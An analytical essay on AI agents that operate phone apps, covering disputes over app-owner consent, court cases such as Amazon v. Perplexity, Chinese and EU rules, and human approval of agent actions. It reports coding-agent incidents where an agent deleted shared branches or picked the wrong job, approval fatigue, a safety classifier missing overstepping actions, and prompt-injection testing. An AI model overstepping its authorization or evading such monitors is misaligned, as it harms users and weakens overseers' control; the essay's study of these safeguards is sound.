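The blocking may have been a security measure or a commercial one. WeChat's explanation is plausible for the first days, because software that injects taps with system privileges is hard for a fraud filter to distinguish from malware. It explains less about what happened later. By October 2026, Tencent's apps were among the 155 that had refused screen operation. Registering a refusal is a deliberate decision, although Tencent may have made it for security reasons.

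Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told a forum in Beijing that the phone had taken a bite out of someone else's cake and might want all of it. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer at the security firm Knownsec, described the dispute as a fight among phone makers, AI developers and app companies over who controls access to users' data. Neither comment rules out a real security problem, and the banks had a fairly good security argument.

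### The owners' case

The banks could not tell the assistant's actions from the customer's, which made it easier for criminals to hide behind an agent. The argument is that a bank needs to know in advance which agents it is dealing with if it can't distinguish a helpful assistant from a thief's remote-control software.

The usual answer is to have agents identify themselves rather than give the app's owner a veto. If an assistant carried a verified identity, the bank could apply stricter limits to its actions without shutting it out. The bank would learn what it says it needs to know, and the customer would keep her assistant. This would solve the technical problem but not the dispute, because an owner that can recognize an agent can also block it. Amazon's quarrel with the American start-up Perplexity was about this point, and an agent's developer has good reason not to identify its software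 without some assurance that the owner will let it in.

Owners also argue that they are responsible for the security of their services. When money disappears from an account, the customer calls the bank, not the company that wrote the assistant. Amazon made a similar argument to an American court in August 2026, saying that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026).

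However, a law or contract could make the assistant's provider pay for the harm the assistant causes, which would give the bank less reason to insist on a veto. Until that happens, app owners have a reasonable case for requiring their consent wherever a mistake could cost money. Their case is much weaker when the agent only looks up a restaurant's opening hours, because little can go wrong that the restaurant app would be held responsible for.

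The owners' third argument is that the service and the data are theirs. They built the app, they pay for the servers, and advertising often covers the cost. An agent uses the service and the data but skips the advertisements. Varakantham expects agents to reduce the time people spend in apps, threatening the apps' revenue.

Frost & Sullivan's *White Paper on the Governance of Invasive Agents* (2026) uses "invasive" for any agent that works through system privileges without the app's permission, a term that implies disapproval. The consultancy estimates that if a quarter of users had such an agent, utility apps such as translators and photo editors would lose 39 per cent of their commercial value, and shopping and booking apps 15.4 per cent.

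The 39 per cent looks too high. If a quarter of users stopped bringing in any money, an app would lose about a quarter of its income, unless those users were its biggest spenders. Frost & Sullivan does expect valuable subscribers to leave, but the effect would have to be extreme to reach 39 per cent. The estimate for shopping apps is more believable. It is also more awkward for the owners, because most customers would welcome the causes of the loss. They would make fewer impulse purchases, and agents would compare prices on several platforms and push sellers to charge less.

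Much of the data in an app doesn't clearly belong to the app's owner. A chat, for example, belongs at least as much to the two people who wrote it as to the company that delivered it. The owner has a stronger claim to data it produced itself, such as a restaurant ranking or a price database.

The owners' security argument is strong for payments and bank accounts but weakens as the stakes fall. Their revenue argument applies almost everywhere, but it supports charging agents for access and doesn't obviously justify banning them. Varakantham suggests that apps and agents could coexist through paid interfaces and revenue sharing. Frost & Sullivan's own proposal also allows agents, provided both the owner and the user authorize them. Agents would use APIs for standard operations and tap through the screen only where no API exists, with stricter confirmation and auditing.

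### The case for the user's consent alone

The opposing view is that an agent may need no further permission once the user has given it a task. Sacks describes this as one of the two basic positions in the Chinese debate. The woman is allowed to order a car in the ride-hailing app herself, so on this view she should be able to have another person or a piece of software do it for her. She also owns the phone, and the data on the screen has already reached her.

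Letting an agent rely on its user's permission works well when the agent does what the user would have done, at roughly the same scale, but less well when delegation changes the act. A person who checks the price of a hotel room a few times a day does the hotel's app no harm, but ten million agents checking it every minute might. Some permissions are also personal. A gym that admits a member has not agreed to admit anyone who borrows the membership card, even to do the same exercises.

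Delegation also affects people who haven't consented. A user can let an agent read her own messages, but the same screen shows what her friends wrote to her. Requiring the app owner's consent as well as hers (dual authorization) doesn't really fix this, because the owner has no more right to consent for her friends than she does. But the owner can at least build an interface that doesn't give the agent access to her friends' messages.

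Defenders of user consent also worry about competition. An app owner with a veto can keep out any assistant that threatens its business, and the largest owners have the most to lose. Many of them also have their own assistants. Alipay, for example, runs Zhixiabao, a "super portal" through which agents can order food and use financial services in Alipay's own mini-programs. A company in that position will be tempted to cite security problems as a pretext for blocking rival assistants.

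I think this is the best reason to limit the app owner's veto, but abolishing it would not create an open market, because the phone maker also has a veto.

ZTE could have refused every developer except ByteDance. ByteDance owns shops and entertainment apps that its assistant could steer people to. Frost & Sullivan adds that agents are more likely to choose apps with a record of reliability, so a new app may never get its first customers.

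Clause 7(e) of T/SIA 050-2025 is a modest remedy for steering, since it states that users should be able to choose among apps of the same type. On the station errand, the assistant would let the woman pick the ride-hailing company instead of quietly sending her to a partner.

### One WeChat message

When a user asks the AI agent on her phone to tell her sister on WeChat that she has arrived, she consents to the agent using the app for her. The disagreement is over whether WeChat's owner must also consent.

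Under the April standard, the assistant needs Tencent's authorization before the user's counts. But the user's instruction and the usual reminder for sensitive actions are enough under the October standard, and Tencent should not ask for anything more.

The user has a strong case here. She could type the message herself in ten seconds, it goes to one person who expects it, and a mistake would be embarrassing at worst. The banks' worry about stolen money hardly applies, but Tencent has some reason to care who is typing, because criminals use hijacked chat accounts to ask their owners' relatives for loans.

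The assistant's use of screenshots weakens the user's case, because screenshots of WeChat may also show her friends' latest messages. If Tencent provided an interface, the phone would need to share only the recipient and the message text.

ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had to stop operating WeChat in December 2025. By mid-2026, Huawei and Honor phones could send a WeChat message by voice, under arrangements with Tencent. WeChat's terms prohibit people from using the service through third-party tools that Tencent has not authorized, so a user who let Doubao operate WeChat risked her account, while a Huawei owner who used the agreed route did not. The two methods probably also differ technically because of these arrangements. A cooperating app can accept a request directly and carry it out itself, so the assistant does not need to simulate taps on the screen. Tencent can also limit the arrangement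 to sending messages or end it.

Huawei's history with WeChat shows how much an assistant depends on the app's owner. Weeks before the Doubao launch, WeChat users reported that Tencent, which owns the app, might have blocked Huawei's assistant, Xiaoyi, from starting calls.

Supporters of dual authorization can fairly say that the system worked, since users got the function and their friends' messages stayed out of a third party's screenshots. A sceptic would point out that the companies given access, Huawei and Honor, mainly sell devices, whereas ByteDance competes with Tencent for people's time and for advertising. We can't tell whether Tencent objected to the method or to the competitor without knowing whether it would offer ByteDance the same terms.

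### Chinese courts and competition law

The best-known Chinese precedents predate phone agents, and they mostly favour app owners. In 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided a case between the social network Sina Weibo and Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken Weibo users' data. The court set out a rule known as "triple authorization", which requires the user to consent to the platform's collection of the data, the platform to authorize the third party, and the user to consent again to the third party's use. Dual authorization seems to derive from this rule, with the agent in place of the third party.

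In 2020 a Hangzhou court ruled for Tencent against the makers of software that let merchants run many WeChat accounts at once, with automatic likes and replies. It ordered them to stop and to pay 2.6 million yuan. But the court distinguished WeChat's data as a whole, in which Tencent had a competitive interest, from a single user's data, over which Tencent's rights were much more limited. A company that collects contacts from thousands of accounts violates Tencent's interest in the data as a whole. It is much less clear how the distinction applies to an assistant that sends one message to a user's sister, and ByteDance's lawyers could argue that this case is different.

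Tencent and ByteDance can also both cite Article 13 of the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which took effect in October 2025, shortly before the phone went on sale. Tencent can cite its ban on circumventing technical protections to obtain data that another company lawfully holds, and ByteDance can cite its ban on maliciously making a product incompatible with another company's lawful product. A court would have to decide whether the assistant circumvented any technical protections when it tapped through an app with the user's permission, and whether WeChat acted maliciously when it logged the user out.

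The Anti-Monopoly Law offers another route, because it prohibits a dominant company from refusing to deal without a justified reason. The plaintiff must first prove dominance, which is hard. The security company Qihoo 360 sued Tencent after a dispute about incompatible software, and in 2014 the Supreme People's Court found that Tencent was not dominant in instant messaging. WeChat has become far more central to Chinese life since then, so the court might well reach a different conclusion now. Tencent could still argue that security justified its refusal.

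Competition law can also be used to restrict agents. According to Sacks, some Chinese experts want to regulate assistants as digital gatekeepers. They worry about "traffic hijacking" and suggest, for example, that ByteDance's assistant Doubao should not be allowed to send shoppers to the e-commerce business of Douyin, the company's own video app.

Regulators have opened up China's large apps before. In 2021 MIIT told internet companies to stop blocking links to one another's services, a practice Tencent and Alibaba had kept up for years. They moved more slowly on phone agents. Just after the launch, industry contacts told Sacks in Beijing that regulators were watching how the phone worked before choosing a response. She suspected that the aim may have been a test case.

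The three classes of decisions in the Implementation Opinions leave out the app's owner, but they concern how much an agent may decide and don't give it a right to access anyone's app. MIIT's October proposal for basic requirements on agent interfaces may matter more. If apps had standard interfaces, an owner could easily let an assistant in, and a flat refusal would be harder to explain.

### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

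The closest American case began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity over its web browser Comet, which includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next, much as the Doubao phone did with its images. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity went ahead, and chose not to label the assistant's web requests as coming from an agent.

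Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. In March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. It found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. In effect, the court applied anti-hacking law to require dual authorization, meaning consent from both the user and the app's owner.

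The appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. In the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the judges reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. That means a person or a company, and the assistant is a tool.
2. To access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers.
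3. The person who enters Amazon's computers is therefore the user, with the assistant's help.
4. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities against liability. On Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers might even face charges for helping Perplexity.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. Its witnesses said in declarations that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, which the court considered a rather abstract injury. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website other than Amazon, and none involved Amazon itself.

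The court decided the case on who enters the computer and did not reach the question of authorization, so it never held that a user's permission is sufficient. The judges limited the ruling to the facts of the case, left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds such as tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They also left open a different outcome if Perplexity turned out to control the assistant more closely than the record showed.

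Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach and on 21 September filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the accusation concerns how the servers communicate and Amazon can prove it, the second step of the court's reasoning would be in doubt.

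That same weekend, Amazon blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, which stay in secure storage. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, which is again an argument about revenue.

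An Amazon spokesperson compared assistants to food delivery apps, saying that such apps should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is only partly fair, because a delivery app lists the restaurant and sells its food to the public, whereas Muse acts for one customer who already has an Amazon account. Amazon launched its own shopping agents in 2025, so its position resembles Alipay's.

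American law therefore falls between the two Chinese standards. An agent's developer probably doesn't commit a hacking offence by helping a user without the owner's consent, at least in cases like Perplexity's. But the owner may try to block the agent, and the ruling doesn't require the owner to let it in. T/SIA 065-2025 places greater demands on owners, but only as a recommendation.

### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

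The European Union does oblige some owners to open up. Its Digital Markets Act sets duties for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates. Amazon's marketplace, WhatsApp, Android and the iPhone's operating system are all on the list, and WeChat is not. Three of the duties bear on agents:

- **Operating systems (Article 6(7)).** A gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective access to the same features of its operating system that its own services use. It may take only necessary and proportionate steps to protect the system. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for Android and rival AI services.
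- **Data (Article 6(9)).** A user can authorize a third party to receive her data from a gatekeeper's service, continuously and free of charge.
- **Messaging (Article 7).** WhatsApp must exchange messages with rival messaging services that ask for it, provided that they preserve its level of security.

The first duty addresses the phone maker's veto, which neither Chinese standard does much about. It could help a start-up's assistant get the same access to Android as Google's own, but it doesn't require a bank or a ride-hailing company to accept what the assistant does in its app.

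The duty on data comes closest to making the user's consent enough. A shopper in Lyon could authorize an assistant to fetch her Amazon order history, and Amazon could not refuse merely because it wants to keep her on its own site. But the article covers only data, so it does not give the assistant a right to place orders for her.

The messaging rule would be of limited help to the woman at the station. If she lived in Europe and her sister used WhatsApp, the assistant's developer could rely on Article 7 only if it also ran a messaging service and her sister agreed to receive messages from outside WhatsApp. Otherwise the developer would need an arrangement with Meta, as Huawei and Honor needed one with Tencent.

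## When a person must decide or confirm

Consent from the user, and perhaps from the app's owner, lets an agent use an app, but it doesn't determine which decisions the agent may make there. For example, a user who lets her phone assistant order coffee may not care which branch it picks, but may want to see the price before she pays.

The Implementation Opinions distinguish decisions only the user can make, decisions that need the user's authorization and decisions the agent can make alone. CAC and its two co-issuers call for clear boundaries between these classes and a definition of the permissions each requires. Users also keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority" over what an agent does on its own (translation by Geopolitechs).

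Taken literally, this is close to a contradiction, because an agent has not decided alone if someone else must make the final decision. The most natural reading is that the agent may act without asking, while the user can find out what it did and overrule it. That works for the choice of a coffee shop but helps little once a customer has read an e-mail the agent sent. The issuers also set no deadline for informing the user.

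The issuers also don't say which actions belong in each class. Geopolitechs lists some that remain unclassified, including placing orders, making payments, deleting files, e-mailing customers, submitting government forms, approving loans and controlling industrial equipment. The issuers don't explain what counts as authorization either. A tap before each action would surely qualify, but a company might argue that a setting the user chose months ago, or a clause in its user agreement, does too.

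The Opinions support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, but the company that makes a coffee-ordering agent will probably set most of its own rules on when a person must decide or confirm.

Courts are one field where work has begun on which decisions to leave to people. 孟 and 刘 (2026) wrote *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to agents in the justice system, for a working group of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions. They see a use for agents in serving documents, entering data and answering simple queries, but warn that judges' core powers could pass to software, leaving judges with little real role. A verdict is therefore a good candidate for a decision that only the user may make. The Opinions' wording is limited here because the user is the judge, and giving the judge the final say does nothing for the defendant, who has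 to live with the result.

### Consent, confirmation, interruption and review

People use "human oversight" for four different things, and a product can offer any of them without the others.

A user can give consent before the agent starts work. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's video app Douyin, relied on such consent in December 2025 to defend the first Doubao phone. Li gave the example of an assistant that orders a car using the owner's location, a ride-hailing app, a map, traffic data and a payment service. Li argued that the phone's owner had authorized the assistant to do all of this, so it had nothing to do with hacking or privacy, as 环球网 (2025) reported in *字节跳动李亮:AI手机助手的本质是机主授权*.

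Users who consent in advance cannot foresee everything an agent will do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's log of incidents with its programming agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of a program), and it began deleting the copies on a shared server. Another wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which might have been a colleague's. Anthropic now treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Li's argument depends on nearly the opposite principle, that a user who authorizes a task also authorizes the steps the agent takes to complete it.

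Asking the user to confirm each action can catch a misunderstanding that general consent would let through, such as an order for four coffees instead of one, but it interrupts the user every time.

The power to interrupt lets the user stop the agent or take over while it works. This needs no attention when things go well, but it helps only if the user is watching and the agent is slow enough for them to step in. The Doubao assistant's virtual display makes mistakes harder to notice in time.

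Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards requires a record of them. The review comes too late to prevent those actions, but it may let the user cancel an order or dispute a charge.

T/SIA 065-2025, the software association's standard from October 2025, requires an agent to explain its abilities and its use of data and get the user's consent before the user switches it on. The agent must ask again if it needs new personal information, a wider scope or another system permission. The user can also review a record of each task. But the standard doesn't generally require the user to confirm individual actions. For many sensitive actions, it asks for an on-screen reminder and a way to stop, so an agent could announce that it is sending a message and send it unless the user objects.

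### The two annexed lists

The standard's Annex A covers actions that affect the user's property or physical safety, and Annex B covers other sensitive actions. Sorted by subject, the two lists look like this:

| Subject | Annex A: the agent leaves it to the user | Annex B: the agent shows a reminder and lets the user stop |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Payments, including password-free ones; transfers and digital red packets; trading in shares, funds and futures; loans | Shopping, ride-hailing and travel orders, without the payment |
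| Accounts and agreements | Closing an account, changing its password, authorizing a third party, giving consent, signing electronically | |
| Data | Factory resets, emptying the recycle bin, permanent deletion | Reading sensors, photos, contacts, messages, calendars, files or the screen |
| Home and car | Unlocking doors, safes and vehicles | Air conditioning, lights, kitchen appliances, car seats |
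| Communication | | Instant messages, e-mails, posts and comments |
| Habits and health | | Learning how the user uses apps and which hotels, airlines, food or shops she prefers; tracking weight, blood pressure and sleep |

Both annexes are informative, which in a Chinese standard means they illustrate the rules, so an action missing from Annex A can still be prohibited if it affects the user's property or safety. The rule behind Annex A is stricter than the usual translation "should not" suggests, because Chinese drafters use 不应 for a requirement and 宜 for a recommendation.

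Annex A fits the Opinions' class of decisions that only the user may make. Annex B fits less well, because a reminder doesn't ask the user for authorization, but the agent isn't quite acting alone either. The imperfect fit is unsurprising because the association issued its lists seven months before the Opinions appeared.

The lists sort actions by type and ignore their size, which makes them easy to apply but gives some strange results. An agent is not allowed to send a friend a one-yuan red packet, but after a reminder it may e-mail a confidential file to a competitor or insult the user's employer in a public comment, neither of which can be reliably undone. When OpenAI launched its first web-browsing agent in January 2025, it ranked actions by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. That approach would rank some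 messages well above a small payment. The drawback is that the agent has to judge the harm each time, which is harder than checking whether an action is a payment.

### Ordering a coffee

Suppose a woman tells her phone, "Get me an iced latte from the place near the office." The assistant works the coffee chain's app through the screen. Under the October standard, the order would go like this:

1. **Setting up.** Before the first use, the assistant explains what it can do, which permissions it wants and how it will use her data. She agrees.
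2. **Finding the shop.** It reads her location and recalls that she takes no sugar. Annex B covers both, so she sees a reminder and can stop it.
3. **Accepting new terms.** The chain has changed its conditions, and the app shows an "I agree" button. Agreements are in Annex A, so the assistant hands over to her.
4. **Logging in.** The app offers to sign her in through her account with another company. That would authorize a third party, which is also in Annex A, so she taps the button herself.
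5. **Choosing the drink.** Neither list mentions this. But if iced lattes have sold out, the assistant may do only what she has agreed to, so it should ask before it buys a cold brew.
6. **Placing the order.** Orders without payment are in Annex B. She sees a reminder with, one hopes, the drink and the price, and she can stop it.
7. **Paying.** The assistant hands over again, and she pays.
8. **Looking back.** The assistant keeps a record of her instruction and of what it did.

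On an ordinary day, when there are no new terms and the account is already open, she would only have to act at the payment step. That seems a reasonable balance between convenience and control.

The difficult case is an app that combines the last two taps. If the customer has switched on password-free payment, the "order" button may charge her at once. Annex A expressly includes password-free payments, so the assistant has to hand over to her before pressing the button. It must therefore detect that the button triggers a payment, but an agent that operates the screen may have only the words "Order now" to identify it by. Payment companies nevertheless let agents pay under their own arrangements.

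The association's reminder applies only to agents that operate another company's app through system capabilities. If the coffee chain offered an API, the assistant would still have to leave the payment to her, but the clause on APIs covers only protection against unauthorized access, so she could get the wrong coffee without a reminder. The drafters may have assumed that the chain's own interface would show her the order, though they don't require that.

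### What Chinese products ask the user

ByteDance's privacy white paper of December 2025, in the translation that Phala published, lists six groups of high-risk operations for which the Doubao assistant needs a second confirmation: permissions and privacy settings, financial transactions, control of the system and device, matters with legal requirements, irreversible operations, and the processing of health data. If someone calls up the assistant while the phone is locked, it also requires authentication before it does anything sensitive. This is sensible, because otherwise a thief could give the confirmation.

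Under the association's Annex A, the agent should not make payments or irreversible deletions, while ByteDance's white paper allows both after a second confirmation. The first Doubao phone was stricter than the white paper, since its assistant refused to transfer money or delete e-mails in the Tsinghua tests. For health data, the white paper's second confirmation is stricter than the reminder in Annex B.

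AutoGLM, an agent from the Beijing company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), needs the user for logins, payments and the decision to publish a blog post, according to *AutoGLM*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT. The user can take over the agent's remote computer, for instance to type a password, and can pause or stop the agent at any time. AutoGLM is therefore in line with Annex A on payments and stricter than Annex B on posts, for which the association would accept a reminder.

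AutoGLM does less well at letting users review its actions afterwards. The index describes its record of actions as highly abbreviated, so a user may not learn much about why it chose one shop over another. The index also puts AutoGLM on the fourth of five levels of autonomy, where the user's role is mostly to approve actions and step in when the agent gets stuck. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Zhipu could thus make the same model ask for approval more or less often.

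The company made that choice available to others in December 2025, when it released an open-source version for phones. The project page, *AutoGLM* (2024), describes built-in confirmation of sensitive actions and a human takeover for logins and captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out software. Anyone can download the code and remove those checks.

Alibaba's assistant Qwen can order from the group's own services and pay through Alipay, so what its users have to confirm depends partly on Alipay. Alipay's instructions for makers of other devices suggest a move towards fewer taps. Wearers of smart glasses pay by looking and speaking, for example by asking to top up a phone by 50 yuan or to pay the parking fee for a certain licence plate. Alipay also lists ordering coffee as an agent service for a robot dog from the map company Gaode. The dog scans a payment code and its owner pays by voice.

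Whether this breaks Annex A depends on whether the owner or the dog counts as the payer. Alipay could argue that the owner pays and the dog only passes on the command, and its software for the dog includes an identity check. But one spoken sentence may then serve as instruction, authorization and confirmation at once. If the device mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", no separate step would catch the error unless Alipay reads the amount back.

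Phone makers' assistants have had trouble at an earlier stage, when they gain access to the screen. Annex B covers screen reading, so the assistants that turned on screen access without asking in the Nanfang test would have had to give users at least a reminder. A careful confirmation before payment would not have fixed this, because the assistant could already have read everything on the screen by then.

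Sacks reports that Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, wants standards, possibly mandatory ones, for payments and transfers. They would require an assistant such as Doubao to recognize a risky step, suspend itself and return control to the user. A mandatory standard would give Annex A's rule on payments legal force, but the assistant would still have to recognize the step. A payment app could refuse to complete the transaction until the user verifies their identity, which works even if the agent has misread the button.

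### Do people read what they approve?

All these rules assume that a person who sees a request will consider it. The best figures on this come from Anthropic and concern programmers who use its agent Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests in the company's figures from March 2026, and 97 per cent in its August figures, published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

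A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97 per cent of all commands. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires deliberately including some among those they review.

In a test for Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During the session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. A classifier, a separate AI model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier let through, so having them review those commands as well would have added almost nothing.

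The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent once they had seen 50 or more requests. This drop is the clearest sign of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes without reading.

It is reasonable to discount the result somewhat because the testers had none of their own files at stake, and people paid to finish a task may well approve commands faster than the owner of a company's database would. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier. But more careful users would have to be several times better than these testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

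A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands of a certain kind. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users switched on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. The share rose to over 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

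Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concludes that human approval is not working as a meaningful control. That seems fair for single commands, but it is too sweeping for oversight in general, because experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They seem to have moved from confirming each step to watching the work and stepping in. If they really are watching, this may be a better use of their attention.

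How often people refuse also depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of its requests about single commands. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down because the user wanted something else, not because of safety concerns, but the user still had to read the plan to decide that.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to phones. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, many in technical language. Someone ordering a coffee sees one or two, about a drink and a price she understands, so she should stay attentive for longer. She would not if her assistant followed Annex B to the letter, because the annex calls for a reminder whenever an agent reads the screen, and a screen-operating agent does that at every step.

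In T/SIA 065-2025, the software association tells developers to control how often an agent notifies its user, so that the notices don't become a nuisance. The standard gives no number, and it treats excessive notices as an annoyance when the evidence suggests they are a danger. The legal scholar Wang Yuan comes closer to recognising that danger. Sacks reports that Wang favours consent that adapts as an agent's use of data changes, but warns that a flood of pop-ups stops working. One way to satisfy both the annex and Wang's warning would be to keep a sign in the status bar while the agent reads the screen, and to send separate reminders only for orders and messages.

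Judging by the figures, Annex A's method is better than simple confirmation for the few actions that matter most. A user who must enter the payment password herself at least has to do more than tap "yes" again. The advantage is smaller if she can pay by glancing at the camera, which can become as automatic as tapping "yes".

The confirmation request should also take the amount from the shop or the payment app, because if the assistant has misread the price, its own summary will repeat the mistake. Anthropic similarly lets its classifier see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. A human approver usually sees the explanation too, and may be persuaded by it even when it is wrong.

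### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to ask

OpenAI publishes the most detailed Western list of when a user must act or confirm. The June 2026 version of its *Computer use* guide, written for developers whose agents work through the screen, sets out three levels. The user has to take over for a few steps, such as the last one in changing a password. For a larger group of actions, the agent asks immediately before it acts. For the rest, the user's original instruction can be enough if it clearly covers the action.

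| Action | T/SIA 065-2025 | ByteDance's white paper | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | The user does it | Second confirmation | Ask just before |
| Changing a password | The user does it | Not named separately | The user does the final step |
| Deleting data | The user does it if the deletion is permanent | Second confirmation if irreversible | Ask just before |
| Sending a message | Reminder and a way to stop | Not named separately | Ask just before |
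| Installing new software | Not listed | Not named separately | Ask just before |
| Moving or renaming files | Not listed | Not named separately | The original instruction can be enough |

The Chinese association is stricter than OpenAI about money and permanent deletion, and more relaxed about messages. OpenAI has the agent ask about messages because it represents the user to somebody else. For the coffee order, an agent following OpenAI's guide would stop once, show the drink and the price, and pay after the woman said yes, while one following the October standard would require her to make the payment herself.

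OpenAI also gives more thought to when the agent should ask. The agent should do as much safe work as it can and ask only when the next action carries a risk. It may combine several risky actions in one request if they are imminent and clear, but should not ask for approval of vague future steps. Each request must explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use any data. The agent should ask earlier when handling sensitive information, before typing it into a form, because a website can read the text before it is submitted.

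This guide is advice to developers, who build the confirmation screens. By November 2026 OpenAI had a new version that relies more on the developer's own software. In one exercise, the program permits a click on only one control and rechecks its position just before clicking, in case the page has changed since the approval. A sample booking agent fills in a reservation, asks before submitting it, and then checks that the site saved the right details. The user can watch, take over, hand back control or stop the agent.

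Anthropic, by contrast, now uses software for most approvals in Claude Code. In "auto mode", harmless operations such as reading a file go ahead without review. A classifier checks riskier ones, first with a quick yes or no and then, if that raises a flag, with more careful reasoning. When it blocks an operation, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the user has to decide. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same for most of its other Claude apps.

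The classifier also makes mistakes. In the March tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, few enough for people to tolerate. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Usually it had detected the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as consent. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, doesn't cover overwriting the project's history. Li Liang's defence of the Doubao phone runs into the same difficulty of deciding how much a general instruction authorizes.

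Anthropic admits that people who carefully review every action may be worse off with auto mode. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Anthropic also cites a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its recent models in auto mode. The result is reassuring for users but is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the same models without it. Attacks on an OpenAI model with a similar automatic reviewer succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time.

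Under the Chinese Opinions, a company could present auto mode as a larger class of decisions that the agent makes alone, as long as users can see and overrule them. T/SIA 065-2025 is stricter. It reserves payment for the user however safe the agent is, so even an agent with an excellent classifier could not pay for a coffee. This rule protects people from bad classifiers, but it may look needlessly rigid if good ones keep outperforming human reviewers.

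### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law deals with human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems. Providers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Depending on the risk and the system's autonomy, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
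- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

If an agent sorts job applications and sends rejections, Article 14 requires that a recruiter be able to overrule and stop it, but not that the recruiter confirm every rejection. The employer must choose someone with the competence, training and authority to do this. In the terms used above, the article is mainly about interruption and the power to reverse a decision, with little on consent in advance.

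Confirmation is required in one special case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. China's draft standard on agents' handling of data also includes human double verification.

The article's advantage over the Chinese texts is that it refers to automation bias. It requires providers to take account of this weakness, which Anthropic's testers showed. Awareness alone may not cure it, since the testers knew they were being evaluated and still did not read.

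None of these duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "AI Omnibus", postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the regulation to 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later. Duties for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, start on 2 August 2028, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*, which includes human oversight among the postponed duties.

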